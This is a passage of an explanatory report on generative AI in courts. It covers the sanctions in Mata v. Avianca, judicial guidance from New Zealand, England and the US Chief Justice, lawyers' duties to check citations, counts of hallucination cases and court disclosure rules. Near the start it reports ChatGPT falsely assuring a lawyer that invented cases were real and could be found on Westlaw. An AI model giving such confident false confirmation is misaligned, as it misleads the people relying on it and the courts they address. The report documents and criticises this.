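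Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. It answered that they were all real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Tests by Dahl and colleagues later showed that models of that period tended to confirm that any case existed, so this check could not show whether the cases were real. It is unclear when Schwartz asked. In his first affidavit, in May, he implied that ChatGPT's assurance had misled him before he filed the cases. In June he declared that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth. Castel counted the changing account against him.

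On 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's warning, the lawyers first admitted what had happened. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and the firm listed three of the invented cases as authorities in their own brief, but soon noticed and corrected the mistake.

### Why the judge found bad faith

Castel sanctioned the lawyers on 22 June 2023. He wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for help, but the lawyers had broken Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates such tools. Under Rule 11, anyone who presents a document to the court certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a claim after learning that it has no merit also breaks the rule.

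Because Castel had raised the issue of sanctions himself, he had to find that each lawyer had acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. If Avianca had asked for sanctions instead, the standard would have been lower, but the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the filing without penalty.

LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing papers without making any inquiry and by lying about his vacation. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and said nothing. He had also told the court that ChatGPT only supplemented his research, when it was nearly all the research he had done. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April.

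Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to jointly pay a $5,000 penalty. He also required them to send the ruling to Mata and to each real judge whom ChatGPT had credited with an invented opinion. He took into account their remorse, their clean records and the embarrassment of the publicity. On the same day, he rejected the bankruptcy argument and dismissed Mata's lawsuit as filed too late.

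The firm disputed the finding of bad faith. In a statement quoted in ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, it said it had made "a good-faith mistake" in failing to believe that technology could invent cases. That fairly describes the filing in March 2023, when few lawyers had used a chatbot, but it does not explain the April filing. By then Schwartz knew that Avianca's lawyers could not find *Varghese*, believed that the judge had also looked for it without success, and had failed to find it himself.

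### Where the human checks were

The Constitutional Court cited *Mata* in T-323 as an example of what can go wrong. In both cases, a professional wanted to save effort and misunderstood what the chatbot was, but what the people involved did next differed.

| Step | Cartagena | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Before using ChatGPT | Padilla had reached a decision, by his own account | Schwartz had an argument to make and no cases to support it |
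| Checking the answers | Padilla promised to check but left no record of it; the wrong law stayed in | Schwartz confirmed two cases, could not find *Varghese* and relied on it anyway |
| Signing | Padilla signed a judgment with his own reasons in it | LoDuca signed without reading the cases |
| Disclosure | Padilla printed the questions and answers | The lawyers hid ChatGPT's role until 25 May |
| Outside check | Gutiérrez and later the Constitutional Court repeated the questions | Avianca's lawyers and the judge searched for the cases |
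| Outcome | The judgment stood, with changes to help the child | The lawyers paid a penalty and the client lost |

The most useful human check in Cartagena was Padilla's own reasoning, because it gave the decision other support when ChatGPT named the wrong law. Mata's lawyers had no other support. Schwartz tried to verify some of the cases, and the Colombian judgment doesn't show that Padilla did the same. But Schwartz ignored the result, and a failed search protects the court only if the lawyer then removes the case.

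Padilla disclosed the exchange in his judgment, which allowed Gutiérrez to test the answers within weeks but did not by itself correct anything. The disclosure came too late for the insurer, which could have told Padilla that he was citing the wrong law if it had seen the exchange earlier.

The opposing side has every reason to look up a lawyer's citations and can also catch a false one, as can the judge. Courts have since caught and punished many other lawyers this way, including one in Colombia whom the country's Supreme Court sanctioned in 2026, as El Cronista reports. A judge's error faces fewer checks. In the Cartagena case, the only court left to correct such an error could decline to hear the case, and it initially declined.

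## What the early warnings said

Long before ChatGPT, some people, including one who had built a chatbot, argued that humans, not computers, should decide court cases.

### Weizenbaum's argument

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program called ELIZA in the 1960s. It is best known for imitating a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what a user typed and turning the sentence into a question. Berry (2023) describes in *The Limits of Computation* how startled Weizenbaum was when people became emotionally involved with it.

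In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that people should keep some tasks, such as judging, away from computers even if computers can do them. He granted that "computers can make judicial decisions" and that some of these might be correct, but he objected that a computer would reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*).

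John McCarthy, a prominent AI researcher, took Weizenbaum's book to mean that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy*, pointing out that he had set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien in some human affairs, because a computer does not learn about the world by living a human life.

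McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answered with the example of deaf-blind people, who can come to understand the world much as others do despite their very unusual experience. This is a good reply to the claim that different experience rules out understanding, but deaf-blind people still have human bodies and families, which a computer lacks.

McCarthy's example does not address Weizenbaum's other worry. Weizenbaum opposed therapy by computer even if it "cured" patients, because he feared they would learn to see themselves as objects. A defendant sentenced by a machine might react the same way. But Weizenbaum gave no evidence for this fear in his reply to McCarthy.

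He also left it unclear whether his objection to computer judges was permanent. He wrote that a computer's grounds for a decision would "always and necessarily" be unacceptable, which rules out computer judges for good. But a few lines later he wrote that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", because nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise. This second argument would allow a wise computer to be a judge.

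Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought people could push the argument too far. Taken to its extreme, it would mean choosing the worst human decision-maker over the best program. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) found a more useful test in the book. A competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. A program is also less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and let users question its assumptions.

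Buchanan's test is close to what courts now call human review. The word "willing" is important because a judge who has full power to reject a draft but never uses it would fail the test. Language models make the other half of the test difficult too, because, as Berry points out, it is often hard to follow how a system such as ChatGPT reached its answer.

### The European charter of 2018

In December 2018, four years before ChatGPT, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) presented an ethical charter setting out principles for AI in judicial systems. The Council is a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states. The commission wrote the charter for the companies and public bodies that build legal AI, the officials who regulate it and the legal professionals who use it.

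CEPEJ (2018) considered systems that analysed large collections of past judgments. It said that such tools "deserve to be encouraged" if they respect fundamental rights, and set out five principles covering fundamental rights, non-discrimination, data quality and security, transparency, and user control. It was particularly concerned that a program trained on criminal cases might repeat the discrimination in them.

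Under the principle of user control, a judge should be able to review the decisions and data behind a result at any time, and to depart from that result because of the particular facts of a case. People should also be told whether a tool's proposed solution is binding, and that they have a right to legal advice and to go to court.

Chatbots met only part of this standard. Judge Padilla in Cartagena was free to disagree with ChatGPT's answer that Colombia's Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably. But the answer cited none of those decisions, so he could not check it against them and had no good way to tell whether to reject it.

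### New Zealand and England, December 2023

The Courts of New Zealand published *Guidelines for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Tribunals* on 7 December 2023. The guidelines cover bodies ranging from the Supreme Court to the board that licenses plumbers, as well as clerks and other support staff. The Courts issued companion texts for lawyers and for people without lawyers on the same day.

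The guidelines for judges include sample prompts, several of them about "consideration", which in contract law is what each side gives in return for the other's promise. A judge may paste in a paragraph on consideration and ask for a shorter version or one in plain English. Asking a model how New Zealand's law of consideration differs from the United Kingdom's is legal research. This needs "extra care" and does not replace a search of trusted sources. Asking how the law would apply to a set of facts is legal analysis, which the guidelines advise against.

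The order makes sense for a reviewer because each task is harder to check than the last. A judge who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph can compare the result with the original. To check a general statement of the law, the judge has to consult a textbook or database. To check how the law applies to the facts, the judge has to redo the analysis, so the chatbot has saved no work.

The guidelines require judges to check any information from a chatbot before relying on it. They also say that a chatbot may confirm that its information is accurate "even when it is not". Schwartz had asked ChatGPT for such confirmation in *Mata v. Avianca*.

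Five days later, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued guidance for England and Wales to judges, tribunal members, their clerks and other support staff. Much of the wording matches New Zealand's, including a note that users could turn off the chat history in ChatGPT and Google Bard but not yet in Bing Chat. The two texts are therefore not independent assessments of the technology, even if two judiciaries endorsed them.

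The English judges listed three potentially useful tasks: summarising long texts, preparing presentations, and writing emails and memoranda. They did not recommend legal research or legal analysis. In practice, their position on research differs little from New Zealand's "extra care", though it sounds stricter. Both judiciaries accepted that a chatbot might remind judges of law they would recognise as correct, but warned them not to trust it for anything they could not verify.

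The English judges required people to check information from an AI tool before using or relying on it. They asked for "care" to ensure that summaries were accurate but did not say how to check them. The current version of their guidance adds that judges must always read the underlying documents.

The guidance also listed signs that other people's work might have been produced with a chatbot, including unfamiliar cases, American spelling, and submissions that seemed persuasive but contained obvious errors on closer reading. If a self-represented litigant appeared to have used a chatbot, the judge could ask what checks the litigant had made. Both judiciaries recognised that such litigants often lack the skills to check legal information, so they may well have made no checks.

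Neither judiciary required judges to disclose their own use of AI. The English judges reasoned that a judge does not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Giulia Gentile, a lecturer at Essex Law School, criticised this in a report carried by Newsday, asking who would oversee compliance and whether there were any sanctions. Her criticism is strong. Outsiders could test ChatGPT's answers in the Cartagena case only because Padilla had printed them, and an English judge who skipped the checks and disclosed nothing would probably be found out only if the judgment contained a visible error. Colombia's Constitutional Court took the opposite approach eight months later and told judges to disclose their use of AI to the parties.

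### The Chief Justice's report

John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, devoted his annual report on the federal courts, dated 31 December 2023, to technology. The Supreme Court's *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2023) begins with the arrival of electricity in rural homes in the 1930s and turns to AI near the end. It sets no rules for AI and requires no checks. Roberts left the courts' response to committees of the Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policy-making body.

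Roberts was more optimistic than the English judges. He expected AI to help people who cannot afford a lawyer find and fill in the right court forms, and he thought legal research might "soon be unimaginable without it". Less than three weeks earlier, the English judges had advised against using chatbots for research. The two views are compatible because Roberts was making a prediction, while the English judges were describing the chatbots of 2023. Roberts also said it was always "a bad idea" to cite non-existent cases, as some lawyers had done.

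Roberts argues for keeping human judges by contrasting their work with that of line judges in tennis. Many tournaments have replaced line judges with cameras, which works because the ball either touched the line or did not. Legal decisions often involve grey areas. At sentencing, a judge must decide whether a defendant's statement is sincere, and a shaking hand or a moment's hesitation can make a difference. Appeal judges decide whether a lower court abused its discretion, or how the law should develop where it is unsettled. AI relies largely on existing information, which in his view "can inform but not make such decisions".

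In his sentencing example, Roberts wrote that most people trust humans more than machines to interpret signs such as a shaking hand, but he gave no evidence that judges interpret them correctly. A frightened defendant's hand may shake whether or not the remorse is real. Roberts's argument about unsettled law is stronger. When existing cases support two different rules, even a perfect account of them does not determine which rule to adopt, so someone with authority has to choose.

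| | New Zealand | England and Wales | Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Judges, tribunal members and their staff | Judges, tribunal members and their staff | General report on the federal courts |
| Uses accepted | Summaries, rewording, speech outlines, emails; research with extra care | Summaries, presentations, emails, memoranda; reminders of known law | No list; expects help with research and court forms |
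| Uses advised against | Legal analysis | Legal research and legal analysis | No list; says machines cannot fully replace judges |
| Checking | Check accuracy before relying on the output | Check accuracy before using or relying on the output | None prescribed |

### Which reasons depend on the model

The judges gave several reasons for caution, and better models weaken some of them much more than others.

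Of the reasons for checking a model's output, invented law depends most directly on the quality of the model. In 2023 the Courts of New Zealand described fictitious citations as "currently common". By late 2026 the best models almost never invented a statute, though they still cited real law for points it did not support. If invention were the only reason for checking, a judge with a good model could already check less than in 2023.

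The bias towards American law is also mostly a defect of the models. The English judges warned that a chatbot's "view" of the law was often based heavily on US law, and New Zealand's judges added that chatbots seemed to have been trained on few New Zealand cases. Developers can fix much of this by training on more local law or by connecting the model to a local database. But smaller countries publish fewer judgments and offer developers fewer customers, so they may wait longer for these fixes. A New Zealand judge cannot assume that a model with excellent results on American cases is equally good on New Zealand ones.

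Confidentiality is a separate risk that has almost nothing to do with how capable the model is. The public chatbots of 2023 could keep what users typed and use it in answers to other people. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary therefore told judges to treat anything they entered as "being published to all the world". New Zealand's judges pointed out that a careless prompt could breach a suppression order, a court's ban on publishing details such as a name. Roberts mentioned scholars' concern that putting confidential information into an AI tool might weaken a later claim to legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications out of evidence.

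A secure court system could solve most of these problems, even with a mediocre model. A more accurate model on the same public service would solve none of them. Both judiciaries foresaw a secure system and said that their advice would apply until courts had one. This reason for caution can therefore remain as models improve, but a change of supplier or contract can remove it.

Better models would only partly solve the problem of bias. Both judiciaries warned that a chatbot's answers reflect the errors and prejudices in its training data, and developers can reduce some of these. New Zealand's judges gave an example that is harder to fix: chatbots generally do not take account of the cultural values and practices of Māori and Pasifika people. A better model would know more about those values, but that knowledge would not settle how much weight they should have in a particular case, which is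 a legal and moral question.

The idea that judging is a human responsibility is partly a claim that machines cannot do the work. The English judges limited this claim to "the current public AI chatbots", which they said did not produce convincing analysis. New Zealand's judges objected that chatbots generate text by probability and do not understand it. Better results alone would not refute that objection, but they make it a weaker reason for rejecting the output. By 2026 the best models earned most of the marks on practising lawyers' research questions, so the general claim that chatbots cannot produce convincing legal analysis is out of date.

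The other claim is that someone must answer for the decision. The English guidance makes judges "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". They would still be responsible if the model never made a mistake. Weizenbaum had already warned in 1972, in a passage Berry quotes, that if no human is responsible for a computer's output, nobody has a basis for challenging it. A losing party can appeal against a judge's reasons and complain about a judge who did not do the job.

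However, a judge's responsibility for a decision does not determine how much the judge has to check. A judge is responsible for the arithmetic in an award of damages but doesn't redo the calculator's sums by hand. If a model became as reliable at stating the law as a calculator is at addition, a judge could rely on it and still be responsible for the result. The strict checking rules of 2023 made sense because judges were responsible for the output of a tool that often got the law wrong.

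Roberts gave public opinion as another reason, citing studies of a "human-AI fairness gap", meaning that people regard human decisions as fairer than a machine's. He was right to add "at least at present", because this view could change as people get used to AI.

### Permission, and how much it was worth

None of these texts banned AI in court, though people sometimes describe them as bans. The firmest instructions in the New Zealand and English guidance were to keep confidential information out of public chatbots and to check the output. For the riskier legal tasks, the judges wrote only "not recommended". Newsday reported Vos as saying that judges "do not need to shun the careful use of AI". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) read the English guidance as permission to use ChatGPT for some tasks and called it an embrace of new technology.

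A better criticism, made by Mack DeGeurin in Popular Science's *New UK guidelines for judges using AI chatbots are a mess*, is that the guidelines left judges with little apparent use for chatbots. Judges could not treat the output as definitive, and they could not enter private information, even though a lawsuit's private details may be essential to understanding it.

Language models are useful for some office tasks and short summaries that are easy to check. A judge who asks for an email moving a meeting to Thursday can see at a glance whether the draft does that. Comparing a condensed version of a single paragraph with the original takes a minute.

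It is much less convincing for long documents. A judge can't tell whether a two-page summary of a 300-page report has left out something important without knowing what is in the report. The confidentiality rule also kept many case papers out of public chatbots, because witness statements and medical records are often not in the public domain. That left mostly published material, such as statutes, judgments and official reports. DeGeurin's criticism is therefore fair about the work of deciding cases, but it goes too far as a claim about all of a judge's work.

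Lord Justice Birss, the appeal judge who later issued the English position statement of 2026, had already used ChatGPT to help write a judgment. He asked it to summarise an area of law he knew well, put the resulting paragraph in the judgment, and called the tool "jolly useful". According to Popular Science, he took full personal responsibility for the text and said that ChatGPT had only done a task he was about to do himself and whose answer he already knew.

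Birss's method fits the guidance that followed. He knew the subject, so he could check the summary quickly, but for the same reason it saved him only the time it would have taken to write one paragraph. A judge new to the subject would have gained more from the summary but been less able to tell whether it was right.

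## What lawyers must check and declare

The warnings to judges are mostly advice, but lawyers have a binding duty to check what they file. That duty is much older than chatbots. Whoever signs a court document is responsible for it, even if a program wrote it.

### Where the duty comes from

In American federal trial courts, the duty comes from Rule 11, which Judge Castel applied in *Mata v. Avianca*. A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every document that goes to the court. After a reasonable inquiry, signers must be able to say that existing law supports their legal arguments, or that they have a serious argument for changing it.

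How much research is "reasonable" depends partly on the time available. A lawyer who has to answer an emergency request overnight can't do as much as one who has a month. But opening a case in a database takes a minute or two, so it is hard to think of circumstances that would excuse citing a case nobody had opened. Rule 11 also limits a penalty to what will deter people from repeating the conduct, which helps explain why many fines have been small. The lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility.

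Rule 11 does not govern appeals, but appeals courts have other powers to punish lawyers. In 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states, punished two Tennessee lawyers who had filed more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* (2026). The court used a rule that is mainly used against frivolous appeals.

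In July 2024, the American Bar Association explained in Formal Opinion 512 how its professional conduct rules apply to AI tools. Under the duty of competence, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do. Under the duty of candour, they must not make false statements of law to a court and must correct any they have made. Under the duty of supervision, lawyers who manage a firm "must establish clear policies" on its use of AI, as quoted by Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data.

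How much checking the opinion requires depends on the tool and the task. This makes sense inside a law office, where a lawyer with a thousand contracts to summarise can first test the tool on a sample. It helps much less when someone is about to file a brief. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit told lawyers to "carefully examine the accuracy of every citation" they present.

The English High Court reached much the same position in *Ayinde* in June 2025, when it heard two matters together. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research done by the client, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators but did not begin contempt proceedings. It also said that more guidance alone would not be enough, and called on the heads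 of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

### How to check a citation

*Farris* shows why a lawyer must do more than confirm that a case exists. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case, and the trial judge increased his sentencing range because he had led others. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed. Howe wrote in his brief that the Sixth Circuit had reversed such an increase in *United States v. Washington*, and he quoted the court as holding that "simply facilitating the offense" was not enough. A full check of that citation has six steps.

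1. **Find the source.** The reference is volume 715 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, page 975. The lawyer looks it up in a legal database or an official report, not in the chatbot that supplied it.
2. **Confirm that it is the right case.** The name, court and year should match. *Washington* passes.
3. **Read the judgment itself.** A model's summary won't do. In *Washington*, the court upheld the increase, so the brief had the result backwards.
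4. **Match the quotation and the holding.** A text search shows that the quoted words are not in the judgment. The lawyer also has to ask whether the court decided the point for which the brief cites it.
5. **Check that the case is still good law.** The lawyer looks up *Washington* in a citator. This would not have revealed Howe's errors, because a citator has no information about how he described the case.
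6. **Sign.** The lawyer who signs should know who did the first five steps and be able to show the results.

*AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (Workplace Privacy Report, 2026) has a similar checklist that includes a case's procedural history, meaning what happened to it in each court. Lawyers easily skip this check, and the brief got the procedural history of *Washington* wrong.

If the first five steps take ten minutes per citation, they take five hours for a brief with 30 citations. That reduces the time saved by letting a model write the first draft. But Howe told the court that he had spent six hours adding to the draft of his main brief, so lack of time was probably not his main problem.

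### What the courts have caught

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court, which has become the usual measure of the problem. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported two early totals, Charlotin's page showed a third at the end of May 2026, and Vaquill AI reported a fourth in October.

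| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 30 May 2026 | 1,522 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The list grew much faster in the first half of 2026 than in late 2025, then settled at about five cases a day. This does not show that the problem has stopped growing, because Charlotin may add a case well after the court decided it. The pace could also be steady because more people are using AI while each new model produces less fabricated material.

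A case belongs in the database if a court discussed AI use beyond a passing mention and found or implied that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin has made some exceptions. The database therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but ignored. Nobody knows how many court documents people have prepared with AI, so we can't calculate an error rate from the number of cases.

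Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were American. Vaquill AI downloaded the data and found that 885 of the American cases (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The few others included experts and judges. American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026 by early October.

These shares show that lawyers get caught too, but not that self-represented litigants are more careless. Far more of them may be using chatbots, and judges may be more willing to write about a lawyer's error than a layperson's, or less willing if the lawyer corrects it quickly.

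Courts usually don't learn which tool was used. In 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Lawyers or judges named a tool in 117. ChatGPT was the most common, but between 30 and 40 cases involved products sold to lawyers, so a firm that bans ChatGPT and checks nothing else would still be at risk.

### Where the checking broke down in 2026

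Howe used one of those professional products, CoCounsel, an AI tool from the owner of Westlaw. A member of his staff uploaded documents from the trial court, and CoCounsel produced the first draft of the brief. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. All three sources were real, so a lawyer who knew only about the risk of invented cases might have felt safe after finding them in a database.

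Howe admitted the errors promptly and took responsibility. The Sixth Circuit still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the officials who could discipline him. The court objected in particular to his reliance on "staff" to supervise the AI's work, when he or another lawyer should have done it. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

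Having a qualified colleague check the citations is not enough by itself. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, Richard Rollo used an AI search tool to draft and shorten arguments. He gave the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and it had trained more than 200 employees.

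In January 2026, the other side told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and misdescribed the cases. Rollo's side filed a correction the next day, but it only removed the quotation marks and left in the false descriptions of the cases. The judge fined Rollo $2,500 on 13 November, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). The judge did not fine the firm, because he or she treated its policy and training as exceptional circumstances.

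That outcome is fair to the firm, which had done most of what a regulator could ask. But it also shows that a firm can have a policy and train its people without anyone comparing the argument with the cases. The failed correction is more worrying than the original mistake, because by then Rollo knew which passages were wrong and could have fixed them by opening a handful of judgments.

Lawyers have made the same kind of "correction" elsewhere. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal judge in Oregon found that lawyers had deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support. Vaquill AI reports that the judge called this a coverup. In another case, a federal prosecutor told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, but didn't mention that the errors came from AI. According to Brinsa, the Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly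 violated his duty of candour.

In *Mata* and *Leiske*, the opposing lawyers discovered the errors. That protection is weaker if both sides rely on AI. In a Mississippi lawsuit, lawyers for both parties filed false citations. The judge called it "an unusual scenario" and removed the lawyers (Amir, 2026, *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'*). If neither side has read the cases, the judge's staff may be the only people who do.

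### How penalties have changed

The typical fine has not grown. Castel imposed $5,000 in 2023, while the median payment in American cases involving lawyers was $3,000 in October 2026. That median covers only the 158 cases with a recorded sum and includes both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees. The largest total was $110,204, in *Couvrette*.

Penalties vary widely, even on the same day. At the end of May 2026, Charlotin listed 13 decisions dated 21 May, eight of them about self-represented litigants. A federal court in California imposed no sanction on a lawyer who had cited three invented cases. A county court in Tulsa ordered another lawyer to pay more than $20,000, referred the matter to the bar and required an audit of the firm's knowledge base. A federal court in Alabama disqualified a lawyer for six months over four false quotations.

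Suspension hurts a lawyer far more than a $3,000 fine, and courts have imposed it from early on. Colorado suspended Zachariah Crabill in November 2023 for a year and a day, with all but 90 days stayed, after he blamed an intern for ChatGPT's errors. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. By Vaquill AI's count, about one in five of the American cases involving lawyers has led to a professional sanction.

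Much of the variation seems to come from what lawyers do after someone finds the error. The Ninth Circuit wrote that an apology and an admission of AI use in the first correction might have earned a lighter penalty. The Fifth Circuit said something similar when it fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. A lawyer who discovers a false citation should therefore tell the court and the other side at once, explain where it came from, and correct the argument as well as the reference. Howe, however, was candid and still lost the client and the fee.

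### Declarations to the court

In 2023, some judges began requiring more than a signature on filings. On 30 May, days after the lawyers in *Mata* admitted what had happened, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in Dallas began requiring everyone who appeared before him to certify either that generative AI would not draft any part of their filings, or that a person would check whatever it drafted against printed reports or a traditional legal database. Starr's reasons were that the programs produce false information and are not bound by an oath to uphold the law.

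Starr's certificate was mainly about checking, but the court's later local rules focus on disclosure. Since September 2024, anyone who files a brief in the Northern District of Texas must disclose on the first page if they used generative AI to prepare it, as quoted in the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). A judge may also ask which parts were prepared with AI. A careless lawyer could comply with this rule and still file invented cases, because disclosing AI use does not require checking any sources.

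José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Philadelphia, requires filers to identify the AI tool, explain how they used it, mark the passages it generated and certify that they have verified every citation. This gives the judge plenty of information about a document that a model drafted in one go. The requirement is much harder to comply with when a lawyer has spent an afternoon accepting, rejecting and rewriting a model's suggestions.

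In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring lawyers and unrepresented parties throughout its region to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. The court abandoned the proposal in June 2024, but was still able to punish the lawyer in *Fletcher* in 2026 without the requirement.

Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration when a document prepared for a case contains AI-generated content. A party who writes a document and only asks AI to suggest improvements does not have to declare it. In May 2026, the court struck a self-represented litigant's memorandum from the record because it cited six invented cases, according to Charlotin's database. The rule has therefore not prevented all such citations, but one incident can't show whether it has reduced them.

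The Supreme Court of New South Wales requires an affidavit or witness statement to include confirmation that AI did not generate its content. Lawyers may use AI for written submissions, but the author must then verify in the document that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case. The relevance check is useful because an accurate citation can still have nothing to do with the dispute.

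Florida stopped requiring people to disclose AI use in court filings. Several of its local courts had adopted differing disclosure rules, but on 28 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) barred these rules from mid-June. Under the statewide rule that replaced them, everyone who signs a filing, including people without lawyers, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

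Signers vouch for a document's "good grounds" only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the new promise about authorities has no such qualification. On a literal reading, a signer who cites a fake case breaks the promise even if they honestly believed the case was real. It is less clear whether a brief "accurately" cites a case if the reference is correct but the description of the holding is wrong. Florida's courts should read the phrase broadly enough to cover such descriptions, since readers are least likely to notice that error.

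| Court or body | Who declares | What they declare |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr, 2023 | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | No AI drafting, or a human check of it |
| Northern District of Texas, 2024 | Anyone filing a brief | That they used generative AI |
| Federal Court of Canada, since 2023 | Parties | That a document contains AI-generated content |
| New South Wales | Witnesses | That AI did not generate their evidence |
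| New South Wales | Authors of submissions prepared with AI | That citations exist, are accurate and are relevant |
| Florida, 2026 | Everyone who signs a filing | That authorities exist and are accurately cited |

### The Civil Justice Council's distinction

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, published its final report on AI in court documents on 29 October 2026. Its working group, chaired by Sir Colin Birss, made 15 recommendations. The main one is for a practice direction that would set out lawyers' existing responsibilities and the penalties for misusing AI. The recommendations are not binding until the committee that writes the civil court rules has drafted the practice direction and it has come into force.

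The group did not recommend a general declaration for lawyers' arguments or a general duty to name the tool they used (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, 2026). It also rejected a requirement to ask the court's permission before using AI (Carolino, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, 2026). But it does want declarations from experts and from witnesses of fact, who testify about what they saw or did.

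The decorator's claim for £2,400 shows the reason for the distinction. If his solicitor's argument cites a false case, the homeowner or the judge can look it up. Now suppose the decorator tells the solicitor, "I think I skipped the primer in the hall." A model asked to polish his statement might write, "I prepared the hall in my usual way." No database contains what he would have said in his own words, so nobody can check the sentence against it. After signing the statement, he may even come to believe the model's version.

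Under the proposal, a witness would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of his statement. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) quotes the group behind the proposal as saying that it cares about the result, not the tool. The witness could therefore use a program to transcribe his interview or correct his spelling.

A witness asked to declare any use of AI may not know what software the solicitor used. Solicitors usually prepare witness statements, as the Civil Justice Council pointed out in its interim report in February. That report had proposed that the lawyer make the declaration for trial statements, covering any use of AI to strengthen, dilute or rephrase the evidence. A declaration from both would be safer, because the witness knows what happened and the lawyer knows how the text was written.

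Experts may use AI for the substance of their reports, but they would have to disclose it in enough detail for the other side to test the result. A fifth of the 525 expert witnesses in a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon had already used AI in that role. The council also cited an American case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which an expert used AI to draft a report and accidentally submitted false information. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported on 9 November that an English judge had given experts an instruction in line with the council's recommendation, without waiting for the new rules.

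### Whether a declaration adds anything

New York now requires people who use AI in its courts to understand the tool's limits and keep fictitious citations out of their filings. Nicole Black, a New York lawyer who writes about legal technology, thinks such rules are redundant even when they require only accuracy. In *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, Black (2026) argues that reading and checking a document before signing it is "lawyering 101". Lawyers also misquoted cases before AI, and judges often excused it as a slip. Black sees the problem as incompetence and would educate lawyers and punish the negligent ones.

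Black is right about the duty. Every lawyer in the cases above broke an existing rule, which the courts identified easily. But a reminder may still be useful, since Rule 11 was in force while American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 a year to more than 300. A specific promise just above the signature might stop someone who has forgotten to check, though it would do little for Rollo, who led AI training at his firm.

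A declaration of AI use could also draw suspicion to the documents that least deserve it, because careful lawyers will make one and careless lawyers may not. The Civil Justice Council added that, as AI becomes part of ordinary legal software, lawyers may soon find it hard to tell when they have used it. It also worried that declarations could lead to disputes over what people should have disclosed, and that naming a tool might seem to move responsibility from the lawyer to the program.

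Supporters of disclosure can answer that a judge with limited time needs to know which briefs to check. This was a good argument in 2023, when few lawyers used AI and many of those who did misunderstood it. The argument gets weaker as more lawyers use AI, because a disclosure on nearly every brief no longer helps a judge decide which ones to check.

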